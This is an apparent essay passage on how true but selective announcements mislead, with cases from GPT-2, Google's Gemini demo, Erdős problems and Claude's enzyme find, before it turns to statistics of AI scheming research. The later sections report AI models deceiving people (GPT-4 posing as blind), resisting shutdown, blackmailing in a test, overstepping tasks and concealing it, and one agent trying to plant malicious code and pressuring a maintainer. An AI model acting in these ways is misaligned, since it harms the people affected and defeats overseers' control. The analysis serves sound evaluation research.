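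In October 2026, the same court ruled against Tesla customers who were suing over the company's claim, made since 2016, that its cars had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the judges found too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen, so thousands of buyers can't sue together for now. The court did not decide whether the claim was misleading, but its ruling makes such claims harder to challenge because few buyers would pay for their own lawsuit.

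### The other rulings of 2026

Cornerstone Research counted 15 new investor class actions over AI in the first half of 2026, nearly as many as in all of 2025, according to Legal 500. Judges have dismissed many of the older suits. In *2 AI Washing Rulings Apply Familiar Securities Fraud Rules*, Bongiorno, Lewis and colleagues (2026) find that suits survive only if investors identify both a specific, checkable statement about the present and internal facts from the time that contradict it. The company's statement that the model repaired the fault would be hard to challenge on this basis, because the company's logs confirm it. The same logs would contradict a claim that the model repairs old faults reliably.

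In August 2026 a New York judge dismissed a suit by investors in TELUS International, who alleged that its main AI product was little more than another firm's chatbot. Mondaq's *Southern District Of New York Grants Motion To Dismiss Securities Class Action* reports that the judge treated having AI capabilities and earning revenue from them as separate points. A lawyer for the invented company could similarly argue that repairing a fault is a separate point from repairing it often.

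Courts let some lawsuits over half-truths proceed. Investors suing the health company CVS say it concealed how far its profits depended on AI. Law360's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions* reports that a New York judge let the case continue on "actionable half-truths" about the effects of that AI use. Evolv Technologies, which sells AI weapons detectors, agreed to pay investors $15 million to settle claims that included overstating how well the detectors work. In April 2026, it asked a court to approve the settlement.

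Consumers can find it easier to get past this stage. In November 2026 a California magistrate judge allowed part of a suit to proceed over how much use of Claude Anthropic's expensive subscriptions include. The judge found the advertising "plausibly misleading", according to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*. None of these cases involves a company that truthfully reported one success and hid a large number of failures, so how a court would treat such an announcement is still partly guesswork.

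### Where no sale is involved

The FTC can act against deceptive advertising, but not against misleading speech in general. One of its policy statements, in the Federal Register (2016), covers only commercial speech and cites a 1980s case on how to recognise it. In that case, the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds had published what looked like an essay about a medical study of smoking and heart disease. The FTC held that such an essay could count as advertising, depending on factors such as whether it referred to a product and whether the company had an economic motive for publishing it.

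An AI company's research post would be hard to treat as an advertisement if it described a repair by an internal model that nobody can buy, but much easier if it ended with a link to a subscription page. Interviews and social media posts vary in the same way. An engineer who praises her employer's product online may be making an endorsement, and under the FTC's guides she should disclose where she works. Executives' casual remarks can also lead to securities claims if investors rely on them. In 2018, for example, the SEC sued Musk over a tweet about taking Tesla private.

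The law protects opinions more than factual claims, but not completely. "This is the best software engineer I've ever worked with" is hard to prove false, even when said about a model. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that a sincere opinion can still mislead investors if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. A company might therefore mislead investors by saying "We believe our model can handle most old faults" without disclosing that its only test gave 2 successes in 100.

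Scientific conclusions are even harder to challenge. In 2013 a federal appeals court rejected a drug company's suit over a journal article that favoured a rival's product. The company complained that the authors had ignored variables that competent scientists would have included. The court treated conclusions about unsettled scientific questions as closer to opinion than to fact, at least when nobody had fabricated the data.

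The law restricts a commentator with nothing to sell less than it restricts any company. If she repeats the story of the repair and adds that software engineers are obsolete, without asking how many attempts the repair took, neither the FTC nor the SEC can act against her. The same is true of a critic who posts the 98 failed patches and leaves out the 2 that worked.

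## Real announcements put to the test

AI companies and their staff made the following five announcements between 2019 and 2026. The five questions for deciding whether a misleading truth is deception apply to them too.

### GPT-2's unicorns, February 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI introduced GPT-2, a model that continues whatever text a user gives it. In the best-known sample, a person wrote the first two sentences, about the discovery in the Andes of a herd of unicorns that spoke perfect English. GPT-2 continued in the style of a news report. It invented a biologist from the University of La Paz, quoted him at length, and gave the unicorns four horns. OpenAI labelled the text as machine-written and added that it had taken 10 tries.

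OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said that GPT-2's samples "feel close to human quality" and stay coherent for a page or more. It also said that GPT-2 wrote something reasonable about 50% of the time on topics common in the training data, such as Brexit and Miley Cyrus, but could do badly on technical or obscure subjects. It listed typical failures, including repetition, abrupt changes of subject and descriptions of fires burning under water.

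Talking unicorns were probably not one of the easy topics. If GPT-2 had a 50% chance of success on each try, the chance of nine failures in a row would be 1 in 512. But one success in ten tries is compatible with a success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 44%, and the label doesn't show whether the other nine texts were bad or just less good.

The labels also don't show how many opening sentences the staff tried and dropped. OpenAI admitted in a footnote that it had chosen the samples by hand and was "thus engaging in some meta-cherry-picking", but said it believed they were not too unrepresentative. It also released hundreds of random samples, so readers could check. One reader on the forum Tildes, in a thread also titled *Better language models and their implications*, found some of them clearly worse than the showcased ones but still extremely impressive. In May 2019 OpenAI released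 about 250,000 more samples from each version of the model.

VentureBeat reported that the models wrote coherent text on the first try about half of the time, but that sentence left out the condition that the topic be familiar. Much of the other coverage was about OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model for fear of misuse. One good text in ten is enough for misuse, since a propagandist can discard the rest.

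A hasty reader might still have wrongly concluded that GPT-2 always wrote this well. But OpenAI knew about the risk and put the short addition right beside the story, so this was not deception. The only real doubt is how many openings OpenAI discarded. The story was an accurate sign of progress, since within four years anyone could get a free chatbot to write one like it on the first attempt.

### Google's Gemini video, December 2023

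On 6 December 2023, Google launched its Gemini models with a video of about six minutes. In it, a person draws a duck, hides a ball under cups and makes hand gestures, while a voice comments immediately, as if watching. In a post promoting the video, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that the best way to understand Gemini's capabilities was "to see them in action" (Tom's Hardware, *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged*). The video's YouTube description included a disclaimer that, according to Android Authority, read, "latency has been reduced and Gemini outputs have been shortened for brevity."

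When Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked Google how it had made the video, the company said it had used "still image frames from the footage" and prompted the model "via text", according to Pixel Envy's *Google's Tricky Gemini Demo*. So nobody had spoken to Gemini, and it hadn't watched anything move. In one scene, a hand silently makes three gestures and the voice announces that the person is playing rock, paper, scissors. Google's developer blog showed that staff had obtained that answer by giving the model pictures of all three gestures together and typing a question with the hint that it was a game.

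Pixel Envy had taken the video for a real interaction that Google had sped up, which seems a reasonable reading of the disclaimer. By Grice's maxim of quantity, someone who lists two edits implies that there were no other important ones. The disclaimer may therefore have created a stronger false impression than no disclaimer would have.

Sissie Hsiao, who ran Google's Assistant and its Bard chatbot, defended the video at a conference a few days later. She called it "completely real" because all the prompts and responses were real, Fortune (2023) reported. But Olson had accepted that the model produced the answers. She objected that the video presented them as part of a spoken conversation about live events. One of Gemini's technical leaders pointed to the developer blog, where Google had explained the method at about the time of the launch. This is a better defence, but it only covers people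 who read developer blogs.

All five answers count against Google. Viewers would predictably believe the video showed a live conversation, but none had taken place. The difference mattered to anyone comparing Gemini with its rivals, since typing out a question and choosing helpful photographs is much more work than talking. The video's makers knew how they had made it and could have disclosed this in seven words, "made from still images and typed prompts." The verdict, held with fairly high confidence, is that the video deceived the general public. The case is weaker for developers, who had access to the explanation, and nobody outside Google knows who chose the wording of the disclaimer.

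The video may also have hidden a low success rate. Google's spokesperson told Olson that the company had tried Gemini on "a wide range of challenges", and Assembly describes the video as successful responses edited together. Google didn't say how many responses failed. Even if none had, the video would have misled people just as much because of how it presented the successes.

Five months later, Google showed a prototype called Project Astra talking about what was in view of a phone's camera, and said it had filmed each part in a single take and in real time. The capability in the Gemini video was coming, and Google was evidently able to include a short statement about how it had filmed a demo.

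### Ten Erdős problems, October 2025

In October 2025, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney was browsing Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems when he came across #339, which looked too easy to still be open, Scientific American reports. In such cases he used to search Google until he found an old solution. This time he asked ChatGPT, which gave him a reference. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find published solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

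At first OpenAI's staff described this correctly. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher there, praised the model's literature search and noted that somebody had solved #339 about 20 years earlier. When the count reached ten, Sellke wrote that thousands of queries had turned up solutions to problems "listed as open". Bubeck announced that two researchers had found solutions to ten Erdős problems with GPT-5's help. Then Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, wrote that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades.

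Readers took this to mean that GPT-5 had produced ten new proofs. Bloom called it "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" on his website means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem, and that GPT-5 had found papers he didn't know. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Weil deleted his post and said he had misunderstood Bubeck's. Bubeck also deleted his, apologised, and said he had thought his meaning was clear. He still maintained, rightly, that searching the literature this well was valuable.

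The words "find" and "open" caused most of the confusion. Finding a solution can mean working it out or looking it up, and an "open" problem can be unsolved or only listed as unsolved. Sellke's post was true if "find" meant look up and "open" meant listed as unsolved. Weil's post was false on any reading, rather than true but misleading, because a problem with a published solution is not "previously unsolved", though he seems to have believed what he wrote.

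The confusion was predictable, and it mattered because an original proof is a very different achievement from a good search. Adding "in the literature" would have prevented it. It is harder to establish what the speakers knew. Weil was careless, because he could have asked his colleague Sellke before posting. Bubeck knew that the solutions were old. If he also knew how strangers would read his post, he deceived them, but his earlier post makes it plausible that he expected readers to remember the context. Carelessness is the more likely explanation for him too, and the quick retractions support it.

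People with much less to gain have made the same mistake. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* follows Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price. On Christmas morning Barreto announced that a language model had solved problem #333, which they believed was the first Erdős problem a model had solved by itself. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, his second of this kind, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

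By 4 January 2026 he and Price had a solution to #728 from GPT-5.2 Pro, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. That month a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open. Using Google's Gemini, the team had solved four, fewer than 1% of the total, and found forgotten solutions to nine. Bloom was surprised that most of the new results that spring came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models rather than from the companies.

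Then, on 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation". Bloom and three other mathematicians later used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. Anyone who had decided in October that OpenAI's claims about Erdős problems could be ignored would have been badly wrong about this one.

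### Claude's enzyme system, September 2026

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found a new enzyme system in the DNA of bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that Claude "autonomously discovered" the system, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into the best-known tool for editing genes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further than the headline in a post on X, calling the find a molecular machine "that we suspect could represent a new gene editing mechanism", as quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. He told the UN Security Council the same day that the find was preliminary but might have uses in gene therapy,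 according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

The scientists had asked Claude to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 Claude agents worked for 21 hours and used some 210 million tokens. NDTV Profit's *Claude Uncovers CRISPR Like Previously Unknown Enzyme System Hidden in Bacteriophages* reports that the search narrowed from over 200,000 enzymes to 3,500 candidate systems, and then to the 20 most promising. One agent noticed a regular series of DNA repeats beside the gene for one of these enzymes. Anthropic named the arrangement ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

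In the technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues add laboratory evidence that the virus makes a lot of RNA from the repeats during infection, in separate units. They take this as a hint that different RNAs might direct the enzyme to different jobs. But they haven't shown that the enzyme is active, and Anthropic acknowledges in its announcement that nobody knows what ART does.

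Many people came away believing something stronger. The Financial Express headline *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours* contains the misreading. So does Goel's (2026) headline, *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, although her article carefully explains that the function is unknown and that the enzyme itself had already been identified. Shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after the announcement, Scripps News reports, though possibly for other reasons.

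Biologists disagreed about how much Anthropic had found. Feng Zhang of MIT, a pioneer of CRISPR editing who reviewed the report, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" and hoped more scientists would try AI agents. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota thought the results very interesting but saw no demonstration of gene editing. Dimitri Perrin of the Queensland University of Technology, quoted in Salon, accepted that ART was laid out like CRISPR but saw no evidence that it functioned like CRISPR. CRISPR's own history suggests that getting from repeats to gene editing can take a long time, since researchers first noticed its repeats in 1987 and took 25 years to turn them into an editing tool.

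Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen raised a different objection. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports his claim that the finding matched work his team had been doing and had shared with Claude. The team had known about the enzymes since 2022 and nicknamed them "jumbotrons", but hadn't published. In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, he says the system is a type of retron, another known family of reverse transcriptases, and nothing like CRISPR. He suspects that Anthropic's scientists guided the search more than they admit or, less likely, that his material reached the model, which he says he can't prove. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work on ART and that it hadn't trained Claude on users' transcripts.

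"Novel" was therefore true of the published record but misleading to anyone who took it to mean that no one had seen these repeats before. Anthropic couldn't have found an unpublished thesis by searching the literature, so on present evidence that mistake was hard to avoid. In the October posts, by contrast, the earlier solutions were in print and the people doing the search had read them.

"Autonomously" is harder to defend. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) compares the announcement with the technical report. In the announcement, Anthropic limits its scientists' part to "the initial prompt and the lab work". According to the report, the search ran without human intervention, but afterwards "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code." The two accounts agree only if the announcement's statement covers the search alone, which readers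 have no way to guess. Amodei's own wording, "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude", is better. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that the lead author came from the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared the Nobel Prize for CRISPR. Even a short prompt from such people may contain much judgment about where to look. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London, however, thought it a real change that the model had to judge for itself what was interesting.

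These complaints have little to do with failure rates. A search through 200,000 enzymes is supposed to discard nearly all of them, and Anthropic published the numbers. It didn't report how many of the other 19 shortlisted candidates turned out to be new, or what came of its other research programs. It did give comparable figures for its protein design work. *Claude accelerates protein design* reports overall hit rates above 20% across 15 targets, with rates for individual targets ranging from 0% to 90%.

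On autonomy, the announcement was at least careless, since the researchers knew what they had directed and could have said so in half a sentence. On gene editing, readers predictably concluded that Claude had found an editing tool, and that belief mattered to patients and investors. Anthropic knew it had no evidence of editing. But it is still unknown whether the belief is false, and the company did publish the correction, both in the announcement and in Amodei's remark that any practical use was unclear. Amodei's phrase "we suspect" is harder to defend because it suggests that some test pointed to editing, when the suspicion rested mostly on a resemblance. That looks more like carelessness than deception, but this is the least certain of the five verdicts. Anthropic later gave the page a summary that describes ART as "an enzyme system whose function is still unknown", though the main heading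 still compares it to CRISPR.

### The Riemann hypothesis, November 2026

Levent Alpöge's proof with Claude is the easiest of the five to verify. It proves the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, and a computer has checked every step. The remaining question is how much one success of this size shows about anything else.

The proof is very little evidence of typical performance. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimated a success rate from complete ignorance by adding one to the successes and two to the attempts. After one success in one attempt, his rule gives a two-thirds chance of success on the next attempt of the same kind. If 29 other experts had tried with Claude and failed without reporting it, the rule would give 2 in 32, or about 6%. Outsiders don't know how many people tried. It's also unclear what would count as an attempt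 of the same kind, because there are hardly any problems like this one. Two slightly older Claude models scored zero on FrontierMath Erdős, but this doesn't conflict with the proof, because those models had a small budget and no mathematician to help them.

Alpöge guided the approach, and by his own account Claude got far ahead of him near the end. So "Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis" and "Alpöge used Claude as a tool" each give one of them too little credit. To separate their contributions, testers would have to give Claude the problem without his approach, and give his approach to experts without Claude. The first experiment is hard to do properly because any model that has seen the published proof might just remember it. The testers would need a model whose training ended before November 2026 and that had no internet access.

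The evidence about progress is much stronger. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for 167 years, so the chance that they would solve it in any given year without new help was probably below 1%. If AI that can contribute at this level raised the chance for 2026 to even 10%, the proof was more than ten times as likely with such AI as without it. This calculation is crude, because progress in mathematics isn't spread evenly over the years, but no plausible adjustment would make luck a good explanation for the proof.

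Predictably, some readers will wrongly conclude that Claude can now settle any open question. But Alpöge was open about his own part, and the number of failed attempts matters mainly to someone deciding whether to spend a year working with Claude on another famous problem. The announcement is incomplete for that person, though there is no sign that anyone meant it to mislead.

### Rarity, staging and ambiguous words

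A simple way to tell these faults apart is to imagine that the system had succeeded every time it tried. If the false impression would then disappear, the rarity of success caused it; otherwise, something else did.

| Announcement | Possible false impression | Would it remain if the system never failed? | Source of the problem | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's unicorns | GPT-2 always writes this well | No | Rarity, which OpenAI disclosed | Not deceptive |
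| Gemini video | Gemini talks about live events | Yes | Staging | Deception |
| Ten Erdős problems | GPT-5 produced ten new proofs | Yes | "Found", "open" and, in Weil's post, a false statement | Carelessness |
| Claude's enzyme system | Claude found a gene editor by itself | Yes | "Autonomously" and the comparison with CRISPR | Careless about autonomy, uncertain about gene editing |
| Riemann hypothesis | Claude can settle any open problem | No | Rarity | Not deceptive |

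Only the unicorn story and the Riemann proof are true claims about rare successes in the strict sense, and neither was deceptive. The announcements that caused the most trouble would have caused it even if the model had been flawless. Knowing the success rate wouldn't have helped viewers of the Gemini video, who needed to know that the prompts were typed. Tesla's product names had the same problem, because the correction appeared separately from the words people remembered.

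These five announcements are famous partly because outsiders could check them, so they are poor evidence that companies seldom mislead people with rare successes. Olson could ask Google how it had made a video, and Bloom could recognise published papers when he saw them. Nobody outside the invented company could check for its 98 failures, so its announcement might never cause a scandal. OpenAI's ten Astra results of August 2026, which it announced without a count of failures, are closer to that case than anything in the table.

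## Claims that AI fails or is dangerous

Critics of AI can mislead people with true stories as easily as companies can, because there are true stories of every kind about a widely used technology. Scott Alexander gives an analogy in *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (2015). If one in a thousand people in a country of a billion is a robber, the country has a million robbers. Someone who dislikes that country can describe true cases for months without repeating one, even if robbery is no more common there than anywhere else.

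Alexander opens his essay by demonstrating the trick. He gives a long list of real cardiologists who performed needless surgery for money, harassed colleagues or, in one case, hired a hitman to kill a rival. He then admits that he knows of no evidence that cardiologists are worse than anyone else, and that he picked them because one had yelled at him.

He also asks readers to judge how common police brutality is from the stories they have heard, first assuming that America has 100,000 police officers and then assuming it has 500,000. With the larger number, the same stories imply a rate one-fifth as high. A reader who doesn't know the number of officers to within a factor of ten can't estimate the rate from stories.

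More than a billion people now use AI. If each asked one question a day, and one answer in a million was absurd, there would be more than 1,000 absurd answers a day. A critic could post ten a day for more than three months using only the answers from a single day. The posts might still point to a serious problem, but to find out, readers would need to know whether the rate of absurd answers is rising, and how it compares with the rate for an earlier model or for the people who would otherwise do the work.

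### One silly mistake

A screenshot of a chatbot miscounting the letters in a word shows a real mistake, but how much it should change a reader's mind depends on how the critic found it. Suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to answer 99% of simple questions correctly or only 50%. If the critic chose one question in advance and the model got it wrong, the reader should be 98% sure that the model is the poor one, because the poor model is 50 times as likely to get a question wrong. If the critic asked 100 questions and would have posted any mistake, even the good model had a 63% chance of making at least one, so the reader should be only 61% sure. With millions of users looking for mistakes to share, the screenshot hardly helps the reader tell the two apart.

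The screenshot does show that the model can make such mistakes, which matters to anyone who plans to leave it unsupervised. But readers usually also assume that the model can't do algebra, because an adult who can't count the letters in a short word probably can't. Language models, including those that Vafa and colleagues tested, can fail at tasks that people find easy and still succeed at harder ones.

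Suppose a critic obtains the invented company's logs and posts the 98 failed patches without the 2 good ones. A trusting reader would expect the model never to repair the fault, when it does so 2% of the time. That error is 2 percentage points, compared with 46 for the company's announcement. The critic's post would be more useful to a buyer who plans to run the model once, but the announcement would be more useful to an official worried about attackers who can try 100 times, because the post hides that the model can repair the fault at all. A critic who foresaw that mistake, knew it would matter to such readers and still left out the 2 successes has deceived them, even if the aim was to correct the hype.

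### Old models and "AI can't"

A failure can be typical of the model tested and still mislead readers who assume it applies to current AI. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how often research papers could mislead readers in this way. From 112,303 candidate papers published between January 2022 and April 2026, it kept 18,574 that tested a named language model on a practical task in fields such as medicine, law and education. It compared the strongest model in each paper with the strongest one publicly available when the tests were run, using an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one scale.

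The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind. That is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart. The gap grew by about four points a year. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was still the most common model in papers from early 2026.

The size of the gap is uncertain because fewer than one in five of the papers with readable full text gave the date of the tests. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the tests took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. But the median stayed above zero under every assumption they tried, and none of these figures accounts for the months or years that pass between a paper's publication and its citation.

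Papers also often leave out the settings they used. Of the abstracts about models that can reason at length before answering, only 2.2% stated whether the researchers had switched that ability on, and the figure for the full texts was only 21.2%. To illustrate how much settings might matter, Gringras and Salahshoor start with a score of 80.8% on a coding benchmark and reduce it to 9.9% through nine downgrades, such as removing tools and using a cheaper model. Most of those steps are estimates and some involve switching to an older model, so the example shows only that small omissions can add up.

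An estimated 52.5% of abstracts draw their conclusion about AI or language models in general instead of the model tested, and this has become more common over time. A sentence such as "LLMs struggle with legal reasoning" is a generic, which readers tend to apply to nearly the whole category. Gringras and Salahshoor describe an imaginary clinical study of GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, tested without reasoning or tools. Its abstract concludes that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis", and a newspaper reports that AI fails at it. The study may be sound, but the newspaper's readers don't learn which model was tested or with what settings.

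They caution that a paper's conclusion isn't necessarily false because it tested a model behind the frontier. They didn't repeat any of the experiments, so they can't rule out that the best available model would have failed too. They also found no evidence that papers with negative conclusions tested weaker models than papers with positive ones, which counts against the suspicion that sceptics choose weak models to test.

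Still, the lag undermines negative conclusions more than positive ones. If an old model could do a task, a newer one usually can too, so a positive result mostly remains true. A negative result may be out of date by the time it is published. Results on old models can still be useful, for example to a hospital whose staff use an old free chatbot and which needs to know how that chatbot performs. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a reporting checklist and don't accuse anyone of bad faith. Judged by the five questions about misleading truths, a researcher who writes "AI" where "GPT-4o mini" would be accurate is usually careless, not deceptive.

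### Chimpanzees and scheming

In AI research, scheming means an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its developers or users don't share. *Lessons from a Chimp*, by twelve researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, compares the study of scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and people took this as evidence that she could combine words to describe something new. But researchers at the time noted the most impressive signs without asking how often such combinations would arise by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed, including a 16-sign "sentence" begging for an orange. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right answers.

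A famous story about GPT-4 has a similar weakness. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the model had tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and had pretended to be blind. People who retell the story seldom add that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing on the model's behalf. Leaving this out makes it seem that GPT-4 acted alone, and giving the number of attempts would not correct that impression.

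*Lessons from a Chimp* also criticises studies that lack a control condition. For example, researchers may tell a model to solve as many problems as it can at all costs, and then tell it to shut down. If it sometimes carries on, that sounds like self-preservation, but the model might be just as inconsistent when given conflicting instructions about something harmless, such as which dessert to recommend.

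Some researchers defend anecdotes as a way to learn about the worst case. One team watched a model lie about insider trading in a simulation, called the example "an existence proof" and made no claim about how often this would happen. The critics accept that an anecdote can reveal a risk. But they compare a single incident to a tennis player calling a good serve out, which could be cheating or an honest mistake. Only a repeated pattern would show which. They also concede that models change so fast that a quick, rough report is sometimes better than a thorough one that comes too late.

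Another defence is that weak evidence should be enough when the possible outcome is a catastrophe. The critics reply that the importance of a question shouldn't affect how anyone weighs the evidence. They are right about what to believe, but people can act on a small probability without exaggerating it. Someone who thinks there is a 2% chance that a strange smell is gas should call the gas company, but doesn't have to pretend the chance is 50%.

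Researchers have since answered some of the criticism by improving their methods. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models in more realistic scenarios and found no confirmed case of research sabotage. A null result deserves as much publicity as an alarming one, though it probably gets less.

### A rate, a count and an incident

In 2025, Anthropic tested various companies' models as email assistants at an invented firm. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the assistant and was having an affair. Several leading models threatened to expose the affair in most runs. Anthropic published the rates and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

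This evidence has a denominator, but every run counted in it used the same scenario. *Lessons from a Chimp* points out that Anthropic acknowledged the scenario closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. Estimating how often blackmail would happen in practice would require multiplying the rate by how often a real assistant ends up in such a position. If a model resorted to blackmail in 80% of these situations, and they arose once in ten million conversations, a billion conversations would include about 80 cases. Nobody knows the real frequency, so the evidence supports the claim that "models blackmailed people in most runs of a test designed to tempt them", but not that "AI models usually blackmail people".

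*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, reports incidents from real use but can't establish how often they occur. The study collected 3.39 million posts on X that mentioned AI and contained an image or a link to a chat. An AI model narrowed these down to 183,420 that might describe misbehaviour, and another scored them from 0 to 9. Removing duplicates left 698 incidents that scored at least 5, from October 2025 to March 2026. Of these, 516 scored exactly 5, which can mean partial evidence, minor behaviour or doubts about credibility. None scored 9, and the only one to score 8 involved an agent that published a blog post shaming a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

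The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so more talk about scheming doesn't fully explain the increase, but more use of AI agents might. If people used agents five times as much and the agents misbehaved at the same rate, the count would rise fivefold. If use grew tenfold, the observed rise would mean the rate had roughly halved. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they lack "denominator data" and that wider use or changes in reporting could account for the rise. They also think the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher, because many people who see an agent misbehave don't post about it.

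The headlines left out these cautions. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds* presents the count as a tendency, which is a kind of rate. It also puts the number of transcripts at "over 18,000", a tenth of the real figure. The OECD's incident database entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), is similarly titled. Common Dreams retold the findings through vivid cases, including one in which Claude Code got Google's Gemini to transcribe a video by pretending that the user had a hearing impairment. That case is a useful example of what can happen, but it would be just as vivid whether it happened in one in a thousand conversations or one in a billion.

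A catalogue of incidents can be informative without giving their rate if readers use it to learn what kinds of things go wrong. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and tried to conceal something, but it never took effective steps to disable monitoring. Although the list can't show how common any of this is, it gives an idea of how serious the known cases have been.

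The UK institute's July 2026 incident was at first an anecdote, but AISI's *Incident Report* provides something closer to a measurement. It describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the worst case, a copy of Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused.

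The rate of bad runs depends on which runs are counted. It is 8% over all 122 runs, but Mythos 5 accounted for 9 of the 10 bad runs and took part in only 43, so its own rate is 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol had 1 bad run in 35, or 3%. These rates are uncertain because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so a single bad run may have caused others.

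Replaying the scenario would avoid some of these difficulties, because testers could start many separate runs from the same situation and change one detail at a time. In its report, AISI couldn't say how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test, so testers could tell the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. If the rate of attacks didn't fall, a simple misunderstanding would be a less plausible explanation. Testers could also put newer models in the same situation. If those models attacked less often but said more often that they were in a test, the lower rate alone couldn't show whether they had become safer or merely better at recognising tests. A replay also couldn't show how often such a situation arises outside a laboratory.

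### Rate times exposure

Rarity may be a weaker excuse when someone could get hurt. The expected number of harmful events is the rate multiplied by the number of times something could go wrong. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 uses will occur about 10,000 times in a billion uses, so a model's harmful behaviour can be rare and still have happened thousands of times.

Small tests are bad at detecting rare behaviour. A 1,000-question test has about a 1% chance of detecting something that happens once in 100,000 questions. If the test detects nothing, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or three million cases in a billion uses.

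Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to look further ahead. For each query, they estimate p, the probability that it draws out the unwanted behaviour, even if the model has not yet misbehaved in response. The chance of at least one bad answer to n queries is then

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is the pass@k formula with a separate probability for each attempt. Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger deployment will include queries with higher probabilities than any in the test. To predict how much higher, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Among the most dangerous queries, the score that only one query in n exceeds rises roughly linearly with log n. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

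The forecasts used 900 queries to estimate the risk at 90,000. For misuse, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is far too imprecise for setting an insurance premium, but it may be enough to tell a developer whether to expect no cases or hundreds. The forecasts also assume that real users' queries resemble the test queries, and they rely on a line based on only ten scores.

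Another method makes the rare behaviour common, then corrects the estimate to account for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling from deliberately unsafe versions of a model, then giving less weight to answers that the original would be less likely to produce. This can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. With 500 ordinary samples, there would be only a 5% chance of finding even one case.

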